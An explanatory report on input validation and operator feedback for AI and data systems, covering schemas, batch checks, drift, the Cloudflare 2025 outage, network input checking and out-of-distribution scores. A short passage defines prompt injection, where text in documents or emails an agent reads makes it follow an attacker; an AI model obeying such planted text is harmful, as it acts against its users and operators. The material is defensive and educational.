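# Input Validation and Operator Feedback as Defences for AI Systems

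## What are input validation and operator feedback?

Input validation means checking data against stated expectations before a computer program, or an AI model inside one, uses it. Operator feedback means the messages a system sends to the people who run it when an input looks wrong, asking them to correct it, confirm it or decide what happens next. Programmers relied on both long before modern AI, in web forms, payment systems and databases, and most of the vocabulary comes from that work. Validation is harder for AI systems because many of their inputs are photographs, recordings or free text, and a valid photograph is much harder to define than a valid postcode.

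### Format, plausibility and truth

A web form asks visitors for their age. One types "abc", another "150", and a third, who is 13, types "34".

In a field for a person's age, the entry "abc" fails a format check because the field needs a whole number. The entry "150" passes that check but fails a plausibility check, since nobody has lived that long. MDN's *Input validation*, a page in a reference work for web developers, calls the format check syntactic and the plausibility check semantic. Both take little code, and a range check needs only about one line.

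"34" passes both checks but is false. No test on the value alone can reveal this, because a visitor who really is 34 would type the same characters. *Meet the data quality dimensions*, a 2021 article from the UK's Government Data Quality Hub, makes the same distinction between validity and accuracy. Its example is that "blue" is a valid entry for eye colour but is inaccurate if the person's eyes are brown. Checking whether a value is true requires other evidence, such as an identity document, a second record to compare it with, or a cryptographic signature that proves where the data came from.

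Input that passes validation is often false in practice. Research from August 2024 by Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, found that 22% of children aged 8 to 17 with a social media profile had a profile age of 18 or over on at least one of the platforms studied, according to the trade publication Biometric Update. When BBC News opened accounts on several major platforms with an adult age, none asked for proof. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) lists self-declared age among the methods that are not capable of being "highly effective", the standard UK law sets for keeping children away from pornography.

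### Accidents and attacks

Malformed input is data that breaks the expected format, type, range or completeness, usually by accident. Adversarial input is data designed to make a system misbehave. The two overlap, since an attacker can send malformed data, but much adversarial input is well formed and so passes checks for malformed data.

Suppose the age field accepts whole numbers from 18 to 120. If a 34-year-old holds a key down too long and enters 334 or 344, the check catches the mistake. If the same person swaps the digits and enters 43, the check misses it. Typing slips happen without regard to the limits, so the check catches some share of them, which a designer can estimate from past mistakes. But it never catches a 13-year-old who lies about their age by always picking a number inside the limits. A message such as "enter an age between 18 and 120" helps an honest visitor fix a slip,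 but it also shows a dishonest one which false ages the field will accept.

Validation can stop deliberate attacks as well as accidents. MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives the example of a shop whose code multiplies a price of 20.00 by whatever quantity the buyer enters. A buyer who orders minus three items gets a bill of minus 60, and the shop credits the account instead of charging it. Requiring a quantity of at least one prevents this attack and also catches the customer who hit the minus key by mistake. The check works in both cases because the harm requires an out-of-range value.

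Free text rarely has such a clean boundary. MITRE gives the example of the surname "O'Reilly". In SQL, the language many databases use for commands, an apostrophe can mark the end of a piece of text. Attackers exploit this to insert their own commands, a technique called SQL injection. Rejecting or deleting apostrophes makes the attack harder, but it also blocks or misspells legitimate names. It is better to encode the apostrophe so that the database treats it as part of the name, though encoding is a different technique from validation. MDN describes input validation as a useful first line of defence against such attacks on the web, but not a complete defence or the main one. It also points out that an attacker can skip the web page and send data straight to the server, so any check that matters for security has to run on the server too.

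Guidance written for AI contains similar warnings. *Input threats*, by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, treats input validation as part of "anomalous input handling", which means detecting inputs that are invalid or very unlike the model's training data, without knowing what an attack looks like. OWASP says this approach is limited because some anomalous inputs are harmless and some malicious inputs are not anomalous.

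In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) had full access to deployed machine-learning systems with millions of users, and found that for many of them nobody could say what a valid input was. One of their examples is a driverless car whose camera picks up a stop sign that someone has projected onto the road. The car should reject this input, but no check on file format or pixel values will detect the problem, because the image file is flawless and the picture does contain a stop sign.

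### The path of one input

A clinic's web form might ask for a patient's age, which a model uses along with other answers to estimate the patient's risk of a fall. The source of the input is the patient typing at a keyboard. The parser is the code that turns the raw characters into data a program can use. It converts the characters "34" into the number 34 and rejects "abc". MITRE recommends making the parser a distinct layer between raw input and internal data, because parsing code scattered through a program tends to be inconsistent, and inconsistencies create weaknesses.

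The check runs after the parser and might test whether the age is within range and compare it with a date of birth already on file. The model then computes a risk score, and the system either books a home visit or does not. Finally, the operator, perhaps a nurse who supervises the list, can correct an entry or halt the bookings.

A designer can put a check at nearly any point in this chain, such as in the patient's browser, on the server after the parser, or between the model's score and the booking. The model can also abstain, meaning it returns no answer and the case goes to a person. Messages can also go at nearly any point, and their timing matters. MDN advises checking input as soon as possible after entry, so that the user gets immediate feedback and can fix the problem. A nurse may notice a missing age a day later, when the only person who knew it has gone home.

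In this report, "operator" means the person who runs or supervises the system. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) instead uses the word for the companies and individuals who build products on its model Claude, and notes that they often aren't watching the conversation in real time. Operators in that sense may be the last to learn of a bad input.

The model in the clinic could be a classifier, which assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as "high risk" and "low risk", usually with a score. A language model works on text that software has split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It produces its answer by repeatedly predicting the next token. The prompt is all the text that goes into the model: the developer's instructions, the user's question and any accompanying documents. An agent is a language model that takes actions through tools such as email, files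 or a browser, and the result of each action goes back into its prompt.

An AI agent's input includes what Anthropic calls conversational inputs, such as documents, search results and tool outputs. Much of this material comes from people unknown to both the user and the operator. Anyone who can publish a web page or send an email can place text in it, which makes prompt injection possible. In a prompt injection, text in the material an agent reads makes it follow an attacker's instructions.

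With language models, the check is often another model. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes a service that runs both the prompt and the model's answer through a set of classifiers. The main ones cover hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and grade each at one of four levels of severity. If a prompt reaches a level that the filter blocks, the developer's program receives an error instead of an answer, and the developer has to decide what the user sees.

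Evtimov and colleagues observed that models in real products often act on the outputs of other models, so if one model accepts an invalid input, every later model processes data outside the range it was built for.

### Counting a detector's mistakes

A detector is a rule or model that labels an input as acceptable or suspect. It can make two kinds of error: a false positive, when it labels an acceptable input as suspect, and a false negative, when it labels a bad input as acceptable. The table shows invented counts for a detector that screens 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are bad.

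| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad input | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Acceptable input | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of bad inputs that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable inputs that it flags, here 198 of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are bad, here 80 of 278, or about 29%.

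Even with a 2% false-positive rate, seven alarms in ten are wrong because acceptable inputs are so much more common than bad ones. The share of false alarms rises as bad inputs become rarer. With only 10 bad inputs in the 10,000, the same detector would raise 8 correct alarms and about 200 false ones, and precision would fall to 4%. An operator who gets 25 false alarms for every real one may well stop checking them, a problem known as alarm fatigue.

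Most detectors produce a score and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. OWASP suggests running the detector on normal use and setting the threshold where the false-positive rate is still acceptable. The acceptable rate depends on who has to deal with the alarms.

Some false positives come from unusual facts. *The Government Data Quality Framework*, guidance for UK public bodies, describes a rule that an animal's date of birth will typically fall within the last 50 years, and gives a tortoise born in 1900 as an exception. Rejecting the date outright would keep a true record out of the data. A message asking someone to confirm it takes a few seconds and preserves the record, which is a good reason to pair plausibility checks with operator feedback.

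Recall is harder to interpret when the system has attackers. The 80% in the table is an average over the bad inputs the tester collected. If those inputs were accidental, future accidents will probably resemble them and recall will stay near 80%. But an attacker who finds one of the 20 inputs that got through can send it repeatedly, and recall on those attempts is zero.

### Failing open and failing closed

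A check can also crash, run out of time or receive data it cannot process. A system fails open if it then carries on without the check, and fails closed if it stops. MITRE's *Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')* lists failing open as a weakness and defines it slightly more broadly as falling back to a state less secure than the available alternatives.

Even so, many systems fail open by design. If Microsoft's content filter is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering, and the response includes an error note to that effect. Unless the developer's program checks for that note, nobody learns that the content wasn't filtered.

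An accident at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, shows both behaviours. Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot, and the model relies on a file listing the features, or traits of a request, it uses. Cloudflare (2025) explained that a change to database permissions on 18 November 2025 filled this file with duplicate rows. The software allowed at most 200 features and normally used about 60. It detected that the file exceeded the limit but had no instructions for handling the error, so it crashed, and visitors to customers' sites got error pages. An older version of the software kept running and gave every request a score of zero, so customers who blocked bots by score would have turned away many genuine visitors, with no error to explain why.

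The engineers at first suspected an attack. The system rebuilt the file every five minutes, sometimes correctly, so the network kept recovering and failing again, and Cloudflare's separately hosted status page happened to go down as well. An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, but the engineers were not confident that the file was the trigger until 13:37. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30. The data alone does not show whether a bad input is an accident or an attack, because the difference is somebody's intent.

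In a 2026 follow-up, Cloudflare traced this outage and another in December to code that assumed its inputs would always be valid. Its software now tries to "fail stale", which means rejecting an unreadable file and keeping the last good one. If no good one exists, the bot model fails open, because Cloudflare would rather serve traffic without bot scores than serve none. Failing open is sensible for a file the company produces itself, but riskier for a check meant to stop attackers, since anyone who can crash or overload the check gets past it. If the check failed closed, the same person could shut the service down.

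## How does a system check that its data is well formed?

Most checks for malformed data compare the data with a schema, a written description of the fields valid data contains, their types and the values each may take. Schemas suit tables and forms, where somebody can write the description in advance.

### Checking one record

The clinic that estimates patients' risk of falling might ask for their age, whether they have fallen this year, and the date of their last fall. The table shows a short schema for these three fields and a record that fails it.

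| Field | Schema | Patient's entry | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| age | whole number from 18 to 120, required | "134" | out of range |
| fallen_this_year | "yes" or "no", required | " Yes" | valid after conversion |
| last_fall | date of 10 characters, such as 2026-11-30; required if fallen_this_year is "yes" | blank | missing |

The parser runs first and splits the submitted text into fields. The program then converts each value to one standard form, here by removing stray spaces and changing capitals to lower case, so that " Yes" becomes "yes". If conversion came after the other tests, the clinic would reject a good answer. A system with a list of forbidden words could make the opposite mistake and accept a word typed in capitals, which conversion would then turn into a forbidden one.

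Conversion can introduce errors of its own. "03/04/2026" means 3 April in London and 4 March in New York. It is safer for a program to ask which is meant than to pick one silently, because a silent choice will store a valid date that is wrong for some patients.

The system next tests single fields. The entry "134" passes the presence test and, as a whole number, the type test, but it fails the range test. "Yes" is one of the permitted values. The date is blank, so there is no length to test. The system tests relations between fields last, because comparing two fields only makes sense once each is usable on its own. Here the patient reports a fall but gives no date, so the record fails again. *Quality Assessment of Tabular Data using Large Language Models and Code Generation* (2025) gives similar rules for a shop, where a returned order must have a return date and a discount may not exceed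 a fifth of the order's value.

A program that stops at the first failure would report the problem with the patient's age, and report the problem with the date only after the patient had corrected the age. Collecting all the failures into one message takes slightly more code but lets the patient correct both at once.

Some ordinary mistakes pass nearly all of these tests. *Data Quality Rule Generation with LLMs* (Glock, Wöß and colleagues, 2026), a study done with the Austrian postal service, lists nine common types of error in records. A simple format test catches a postcode written "A-1220" instead of "1220". But when people type "Unknown" into a required street field or give 1 January 1900 as a date of birth, the entry passes the presence test although the information is missing. Others put their first name in the last-name field.

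Contradictions between fields are even harder to detect. To check that a postcode matches a city, a system needs a list of all the valid pairs, because Vienna has 23 postcodes and the postcode 4232 covers nine municipalities. Somebody has to keep that list up to date. The effort can be worthwhile, because Austria has both a Linz and a Lienz, and a parcel addressed to the wrong one may not arrive.

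### Checking a whole batch

Data for machine learning usually arrives in batches of thousands or millions of records, and a batch can be wrong even if every record in it is valid. *Auto-Validate by-History* (Tu, He and colleagues, 2023) describes a case from Google's search ranking in which a program that recorded the age of web documents in days switched to hours. A 30-day-old document was then recorded as having an age of 720. A range check would miss the error, because many documents really are 720 days old. But the average age in the batch would rise 24-fold, which a check on the average would easily catch.

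In a case like this, the model keeps producing predictions, but they are worse, and nobody gets an error message. Engineers therefore write constraints on batches as well as on records. For example, they require that at least 99% of rows have a value in a given column, that no review number occurs twice, and that the number of rows stays close to yesterday's. Two open-source tools, Great Expectations and Amazon's Deequ, let them write each constraint in about a line.

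Many models are first built without automatic data checks. For *It Comes in Notebooks*, Shome, Cruz and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners about moving models from prototypes into products. Data scientists usually build prototypes in notebooks, documents that mix code with its results, and check the data by looking at the tables and charts as they go. Once the code runs by itself every night, engineers have to replace this inspection with data quality assertions, invented test data and checks that stop the pipeline. Shome and colleagues call the postponed work "oversight debt".

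*Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) describes a system at Google that much of current practice goes back to. Hundreds of product teams were already using it on several petabytes of data a day. The system drafts a schema from a sample of data. If a feature (one of the model's input variables) appears in every record, the draft makes it compulsory, and if it takes only a handful of values, the draft lists them as the permitted ones. Engineers then edit the draft, since the sample may lack rare but valid values.

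A Google schema can set a feature's type, the minimum share of records that must contain it, how many values it may have in one record, and which values are allowed. Engineers can also mark a feature as experimental or in production, because an anomaly in an experimental feature is less serious. The system compares each new batch with the schema and reports the differences. An engineer then decides whether the data is wrong or the schema is out of date. For example, if a shop starts to accept a new payment method, the system correctly reports a new value, and the engineer should add it to the schema.

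### Comparing training data with live data

Checks on a single batch miss some of the most damaging faults. In the Google team's example, an engineer introduces a bug while tidying up some code. For some live requests, a call to another system now fails, and the program records the failure by setting a feature to -1. The feature is an integer, so -1 is a legal value and the batch passes. The model still makes predictions, but they are less accurate for the affected requests. The live data then becomes part of the next training set, and the next model learns from the bad values. This repeats each time the model is retrained, until somebody finds the bug.

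The system compares two sets of data to find training-serving skew, which is a difference between the data a model learns from and the data it receives in use, and drift, which is a change from one batch to the next. One Google team had a product that collected feedback inside apps. The values of one feature were in lower case in the live data but in mixed capitals in the training data, because separate pieces of code produced the two, and the model treated the two forms as unrelated values. The team converted the training data to lower case, and the model measurably improved.

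For a feature with a fixed list of values, Google's measure of the difference is

d∞(p, q) = maxᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

where pᵢ is the share of records with value i in one set of data and qᵢ is its share in the other. In words, it is the largest change in any one value's share. Suppose 50% of yesterday's customers paid in cash, 40% by card and 10% by voucher, and today the shares are 47%, 42% and 11%. The changes are 3, 2 and 1 percentage points, so d∞ is 0.03. With a limit of 0.01 this raises an alarm, and the engineer can see at once that cash payments are responsible.

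A statistician might instead use a chi-square test, which measures whether a difference is larger than chance would explain. But with enough data, almost any difference will exceed that threshold. Suppose 100 million records should split evenly between two values, and 0.01% of them, or 10,000, move from one value to the other. The chi-square statistic adds up (observed − expected)² / expected over the values, which gives 10,000² / 50,000,000 twice, or 4, above the usual alarm threshold of 3.84. With only 10,000 records, the same 0.01% is a single record, and the statistic is 0.0004. d∞ is 0.0001 in both cases, because the shares changed by the same small amount.

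In the Google team's trials with 100 million data points, a chi-square test raised an alarm 7 times out of 10 when only 0.01% of the points were changed. The alarms were correct, but engineers would not want to be alerted to such a small change. It matters more here whether a change is large enough to affect the model than whether it is real.

The measure d∞ can also miss faults that affect few requests. If the -1 bug affects 3% of requests, the share of -1 rises from zero to 3%, and a limit of 0.01 catches it. If it affects 0.5% of requests, d∞ is about 0.005 and there is no alarm, even if those requests all come from one small group of customers who now get useless predictions. Once the bad records enter the training set, training and live data contain the same fault and match again, so an engineer who dismisses the first alarm may not get another.

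The Google system also uses the schema to test code. It generates random records that satisfy the schema and feeds them to the training program. If the program takes the logarithm of a feature and the schema allows that feature to be zero, the program will fail on a generated record before it processes a real one. The engineer then either tightens the schema or repairs the code. Chen, Phani and Schelter (2026), in *PrismaDV*, object that this is often impractical outside model training, because many programs that use data have side effects. A program that emails customers, for example, would send emails during the test.

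The Google team examined over 700 pipelines across 30 days, and counted an anomaly as fixed if two clean days followed it.

| Anomaly | Pipelines where it occurred | Fixed, where it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| New column, absent from the schema | 10% | 65% |
| Column missing from the data | 6% | 53% |
| Value not on the permitted list | 6% | 66% |
| Too few records contain a feature | 3% | 82% |
| No data at all | 3% | 65% |
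| Number out of range | 1% | 77% |
| Wrong type | under 1% | 100% |

Most of the common anomalies are the kind that arise when one team changes its data without telling another. Engineers fixed every wrong type, probably because a wrong type tends to break the training program, but nearly half of the missing columns stayed missing. The model may no longer have needed some of them. An anomaly counted as fixed after two days without an alert, so some faults may have gone away by themselves. Still, engineers resolved most of what the system flagged, which they probably wouldn't have done if the alarms had usually been wrong.

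### When a check has no planned response

The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025 occurred when an oversized feature file crashed the software that read it. The query that built the file retrieved every column of a table with a certain name, but did not specify which database to look in. When engineers changed the permissions at 11:05 UTC so that users could see the descriptions of a second set of tables, the query began returning the table's columns twice.

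Engineers had set the limit of 200 features so that the software could reserve memory in advance, not to check data quality. When the file exceeded the limit, the newer version of Cloudflare's proxy, the program that handles all customer traffic, reached a line of code that assumes success and halts the program otherwise. The older version kept running with its bot scores stuck at zero, and customers who did not use the scores noticed nothing.

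Other services depended on the proxy, including the one that lets customers log in to Cloudflare's control panel. At 13:05 engineers moved two of these services back to an older version, which reduced the damage. At 14:24 they stopped the system from producing new files, then manually queued an old file and restarted the proxy. The last services recovered at 17:06. Cloudflare called the outage its worst since 2019.

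Two of the simplest batch constraints would have caught the fault: no feature may appear twice, and the number of rows must stay close to the previous file's. But these checks have to run before the file goes out. The only check ran at the end, on every machine at nearly the same time, and the code crashed when the check failed. Cloudflare had trusted the file because its own systems produced it. It has since decided to check such files as strictly as data from users.

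A check therefore needs a planned response, and the right one depends on the data. A web form can ask the patient to try again. A nightly pipeline can set a batch aside until an engineer looks at it. For the feature file, Cloudflare now falls back on the last good version. According to its 2026 follow-up, the company also releases most changes of this kind gradually and withdraws them automatically if errors rise. Gradual release can catch faults that no rule covers if they cause visible trouble, such as a crash, but it may miss a fault that only sets a score to zero.

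Keeping the last good file works only if old data is still usable. An hour-old list of features is nearly as good as a new one, but a system using an hour-old network map may send traffic down a cable that somebody has since cut.

### Partial faults in valid data

The best evidence on how often simple checks fail comes from outside AI, and concerns network maps. Large cloud companies run private networks between their data centres, and a central program, the controller, decides which route each stream of traffic takes. Its inputs are a map of the working links with their capacities and a table of how much traffic needs to be sent from each place to every other. *CrossCheck* (Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) examines every major outage of one such network over five years. Incorrect inputs to the controller were the most common cause, accounting for more than a third of the outages.

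In one outage, an update introduced a bug into the programs that build the map. They no longer waited for every router to reply, so their map was missing about a third of the available capacity. The controller checked that neither the map nor any region was empty, and this map passed. The controller then calculated the best routes for the incomplete map, and real traffic slowed down or got lost. In another outage, a check made sure that no city had lost all its routers, so it missed a bug that removed many of the routers from many of the cities.

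A stricter rule that rejects any map with a third of its capacity missing would also reject a correct map after an earthquake, when the controller most needs one. Operators told Krentsel and colleagues that such rules pile up after each incident and need constant updating.

CrossCheck is a system that compares the inputs with independent measurements. The router at one end of a link should receive what the router at the other end sends, and the traffic entering a router should equal the traffic leaving it. Suppose a router receives 100, 40 and 60 units of traffic on three links and sends out 50 and 70 on two others. It should be sending out 80 on its sixth link. If the counters at both ends of that link read zero, CrossCheck can use measurements from neighbouring routers to outvote them.

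Real measurements never match exactly, so CrossCheck tolerates some disagreement. On the network in the study, it counts a link as consistent if the controller's predicted traffic is within about 5.6% of what the routers measured, and it accepts the traffic table if more than 71.4% of links are consistent. Both thresholds came from two weeks of normal operation. The reasoning is that a faulty router affects only the links around it, while a faulty table affects links everywhere. Krentsel and colleagues also proved that the chance of a false alarm shrinks exponentially as the number of links grows, if errors on different links are independent. With these thresholds, their formula gives a false alarm rate below about 3.5% for 1,000 links and below one in ten million for 5,000.

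CrossCheck ran alongside the real network for four weeks without being able to affect it. It raised no false alarms and caught the one known fault, in which a new release doubled every entry in a copy of the traffic table. The existing checks had missed this fault, and people took most of three days to notice it. One real fault is weak evidence for the detection rate, so the simulation results matter more. In simulation, CrossCheck caught every case where bugs removed 5% or more of the traffic from the table, and it raised no false alarms even when 30% of the counters read zero.

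The low rate of false alarms is essential because the controller gets new inputs every few minutes and nearly all of them are correct. With a check every five minutes, a 1% false-positive rate would cause about three false alarms a day. The method also needs several measurements of the same thing. Networks provide many, but a patient's answer to "Have you fallen this year?" may be the only record.

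### Generating and updating checks automatically

Large companies have thousands of pipelines whose tables can have hundreds of columns, and nobody can write good constraints for all of them by hand. Tu and colleagues at Microsoft derived the constraints from each pipeline's past runs. If a pipeline has always produced 50 rows, one for each US state, a run with 10 rows is probably broken. For less regular data, the method picks the statistics and limits that catch the most faults while keeping the false alarm rate below a ceiling such as 0.01%.

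The ceiling is hard to respect. Chebyshev's inequality guarantees, for almost any data, that at most 1/k² of values lie more than k standard deviations from the average. Reducing that share to 0.01% requires a k of 100, a limit so loose that few faults would reach it. Averages of many values, however, follow a bell curve, so about four standard deviations are enough for them. The method uses both kinds of results, so it can work with only a few days of history. On 2,000 of Microsoft's pipelines, it did substantially better than commercial tools. *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes Meta's GATE, which had a similar aim and whose alarms were on average 2.1 times as precise as those of an earlier method.

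Chen and colleagues argue against deriving checks from past data, or at least from past data alone, because what counts as an error depends on the program that uses the data. They imagine a travel company that checks its bookings with constraints from Deequ. One night the constraints miss a completed booking with no email address, because only completed bookings need one, and a program that emails discounts to customers crashes. The next night the constraints reject a batch because it contains the unfamiliar country code "GER", which every program can handle. The engineers let the batch through, but its revenue figures are all the same, and another program crashes when it divides by their spread, which is zero.

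PrismaDV, a system built by Chen and colleagues, has a language model read the code of each program that uses the data. The model finds which columns the code uses, lists the code's assumptions about them, and writes a constraint for each one. They tested the system on 63 pieces of code, each with one good and one bad batch of data.

| Method | Good batches rejected (of 63) | Bad batches missed (of 63) |
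|---|---|---|
| Deequ | 19 | 36 |
| TensorFlow Data Validation (Google) | 31 | 31 |
| GPT-5 with a single prompt | 33 | 6 |
| PrismaDV with GPT-5 | 2 | 15 |

The comparison is slightly unfair to Amazon's and Google's tools, which suggest constraints for an engineer to edit, because the test used the suggestions unedited. The more interesting contrast is between the last two rows, which use the same language model. When prompted directly for constraints, the model produced ones so strict that they rejected more than half of the good data. Making it work through the code step by step removed nearly all of those false alarms, but it then missed more of the bad batches. That is usually worthwhile in production, where most batches are good. Even so, at 2 wrong rejections in 63, or about 3%, a company with 300 good batches a night would get nine or ten false alarms.

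Engineers can improve the constraints over time. *Will This Data Break My Task?* (2026) demonstrates PrismaDV as an interactive tool that shows them each assumption next to the lines of code it came from. They can also record which alarms preceded a real failure, and the system uses these records to rewrite its instructions to the language model. Engineers learn very little from a constraint that passes, but if one fails and the program then runs normally, they know the alarm was false.

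Glock and colleagues generate validation rules from past failures. When a bad record causes a problem, such as a parcel that could not be delivered, their system gives the record to a language model and asks for rules that would have caught it. It then discards duplicates, rules that do not run, and rules that miss the original record. This automates what engineers already do after an incident, and it has the same drawback that a failure must happen before there is a rule to catch it.

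How well the rules work depends on the type of error. Glock and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number with a maximum of 1. Rules for unwanted extra text in a field, like a district name after a postcode, scored 0.87, while rules for contradictions between fields scored only 0.4. The average was 0.66. Telling the model which column was wrong, and in what way, raised the score by an average of 0.33 over showing it only the bad record. A clerk who can say "the postcode doesn't match the city" can therefore help improve the rules considerably, even if the clerk cannot write one.

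The finished sets were small, with between 2 and 136 rules. When Glock and colleagues allowed no false alarms, the rules caught at least half of the bad records in four of their five datasets. In the fifth, which held tax records, accepting six false alarms raised the share caught by about 70 percentage points, to 99.6%. In a dataset of flight records, loosening the limit on false alarms raised the share by only 9 points and produced many more false alarms. A company would have to test different limits on its own data before choosing one.

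Rules also go out of date. *Towards Next Generation Data Engineering Pipelines* (Kramer, Restat and colleagues, 2025) describes a laboratory that tracks where people look on a screen. After the laboratory replaces the screen, the horizontal positions rise from around 300 to around 1,400, and the old limits reject good data. An update to the tracking device then renames two columns, and the pipeline breaks. The paper proposes pipelines that detect such changes and adapt without an engineer.

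Adapting to a renamed column is fairly safe, since the values stay the same. Adapting to new values is riskier because a new screen and a bug can produce the same kind of shift. A pipeline that widened its own limits would have ended up accepting Google's -1, or ages in hours. Someone who knows that the laboratory bought a new screen can tell the two causes apart in seconds, so it makes sense for the software to propose new limits and for a person to approve them.

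## How can a system recognise an input it was not trained to handle?

Suppose someone uploads a photograph of a cat to a model that detects lung disease in chest X-rays. If the file has the right format and dimensions, it passes schema validation. The model then scores it for each disease on its list, because "this is a cat" is not one of its possible outputs.

A hospital is more likely to send a chest X-ray model an X-ray of the wrong body part than an unrelated image, such as a photo of a cat. A patient may have several body parts X-rayed in one visit, and if staff mix up the labels, the model may receive a knee X-ray. Wollek, Willem and colleagues (2022), in *A knee cannot have lung disease*, gave a widely used type of chest X-ray model thousands of images of hands, arms and other body parts. Without an added detector, it rejected none of them. If a hospital uses such a model to decide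 which X-rays a doctor reads first, the doctor could see an X-ray of a healthy knee before one of a collapsed lung.

Unsuitable images are common in practice. *AI-Based CXR First Reading* describes a chest X-ray model that processed 5,373 studies from Moscow clinics in late 2020. All were in the standard medical file format, but the researchers later excluded 621, about 12%, mostly because the patient was side-on or rotated, or because the image showed another part of the body.

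An out-of-distribution input is unlike the model's training data, even if its format is correct. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes out-of-distribution detection, which examines inputs one at a time, from drift detection, which compares whole batches.

### Why "valid" is hard to define

A schema for chest X-rays can require a greyscale image of a certain size, but a knee X-ray meets that requirement too. Checking that the image shows a chest takes another model that can recognise one. Free text is no easier to check, because a patient can describe the same symptom in hundreds of ways, with spelling mistakes, and a paragraph about football contains the same kinds of characters as a description of symptoms.

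Speech poses a further problem because a valid input and an invalid one can contain the same words. Evtimov and colleagues argue that a secure voice-command system should reject a recording of its owner's voice. But when they wrote in 2020, such checks were less reliable than the models they protected, and the standard dataset for detecting played-back speech had only 18,000 utterances, compared with over 65,000 in one for recognising spoken commands.

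Whether an input is valid also depends on the model. *MLGuard* (Wong, Barnett and colleagues, 2023) describes software that detects epileptic seizures in recordings of brain activity. A child's recording has the same format as an adult's, but a model trained on adults may misclassify it. Different electrode positions can cause the same problem. The paper proposes giving each model a written contract that combines a schema check with an out-of-distribution detector. In its sample contract, a schema violation stops the program, while the detector only logs a warning if it is at least 95% confident that an input is out of distribution. The milder response makes sense because the detector can only estimate whether an input is unfamiliar, while the schema check can establish for certain that a format is wrong.

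### Scoring how familiar an input is

Most detectors work with a finished model and don't require retraining. They compute a score from numbers that the model already produces.

An image classifier first converts the picture into a list of internal features, which are numbers that help it tell the classes apart. From these it computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities that add up to 1:

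pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The simplest familiarity score is the maximum softmax probability, which is the largest probability the classifier assigns to any class. If three classes have logits of 6, 2 and 1, their exponentials are about 403, 7.4 and 2.7, so the first class gets a probability of 403/413.5, or 97.6%. The score is meant to be lower for unfamiliar images.

Now suppose an unfamiliar image produces logits of 1, −3 and −4. Each is five lower than before, which suggests that the image matches none of the classes well. But softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the maximum is still 97.6%. The energy score keeps the information that softmax discards:

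E(x) = −log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The energy is −6.02 for the first image and −1.02 for the second, and a higher energy means a less familiar input.

Both scores fail if an unfamiliar image produces a large logit. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from a model that identifies surgical instruments in videos of gallbladder operations. The model's average confidence was 79% when it labelled familiar images "grasper", but 94% when it gave that label to images of robotic instruments from kidney operations on pigs. Its confidence was higher for the unfamiliar instruments because their internal features were close to those of graspers.

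A third family of scores skips the logits and measures how far an input's internal features lie from those of the training data. The Mahalanobis distance does this with an average μₖ for each class and a matrix Σ that describes how the features usually vary together. For an input with features f, it is

d(x) = minₖ √[(f − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μₖ)]

The Mahalanobis distance is roughly the number of standard deviations between the input and the nearest class average. If one feature typically varies by 1 and another by 10, a gap of 5 is large for the first and small for the second.

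The formula assumes that each class forms an oval cloud of points, which is often untrue. It is also sensitive to the overall size of the features, so an unfamiliar image with small feature values can appear closer to a class than it should. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) corrects this by rescaling every image's features to the same overall size before measuring the distance. A nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about shape and measures the distance to the closest training examples, but the system has to store the training examples and search them for every new input.

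*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) uses an older idea, the range check that a web form applies to an age. The method sorts the training images into groups of similar ones and records the lowest and highest value of each internal feature in each group. For a new image, it counts how many features fall outside these limits. Unlike the limits in a web form, these come from data and apply to thousands of numbers inside the model.

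### From a score to a decision

The detector flags an input x if its score S(x) exceeds a threshold τ, with higher scores for less familiar inputs. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use AUROC, the area under a curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The AUROC equals the chance that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one. Suppose two unfamiliar images score 9 and 5, and three familiar ones score 6, 2 and 1. The unfamiliar image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 83%, compared with 50% for guessing.

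An operator needs to know how many false alarms a detector will raise. The usual measure is FPR95, the false-positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs. Some papers, such as Gutbrod and colleagues', swap the roles and set the threshold where the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs. A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. In one of the tests below, a nearest-neighbour detector had an AUROC of 90% and an FPR95 of 34%.

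### Very different and slightly different inputs

In benchmarks, unfamiliar inputs are "far" if they differ greatly from the training data and "near" if they differ only slightly. The table gives averages that Yahiaoui and colleagues report for a standard image classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The far images include close-ups of textures, and the near ones show objects and animals that resemble those in the 1,000 categories but belong to none of them. The SCALE method adjusts the model's internal features before computing the energy score.

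| Score | Far: AUROC | Far: FPR95 | Near: AUROC | Near: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 85% | 51% | 76% | 66% |
| Energy | 89% | 38% | 76% | 69% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 74% | 63% | 55% | 85% |
| Nearest neighbours | 90% | 34% | 71% | 71% |
| Bounding boxes | 95% | 22% | 79% | 66% |
| SCALE | 97% | 17% | 81% | 60% |

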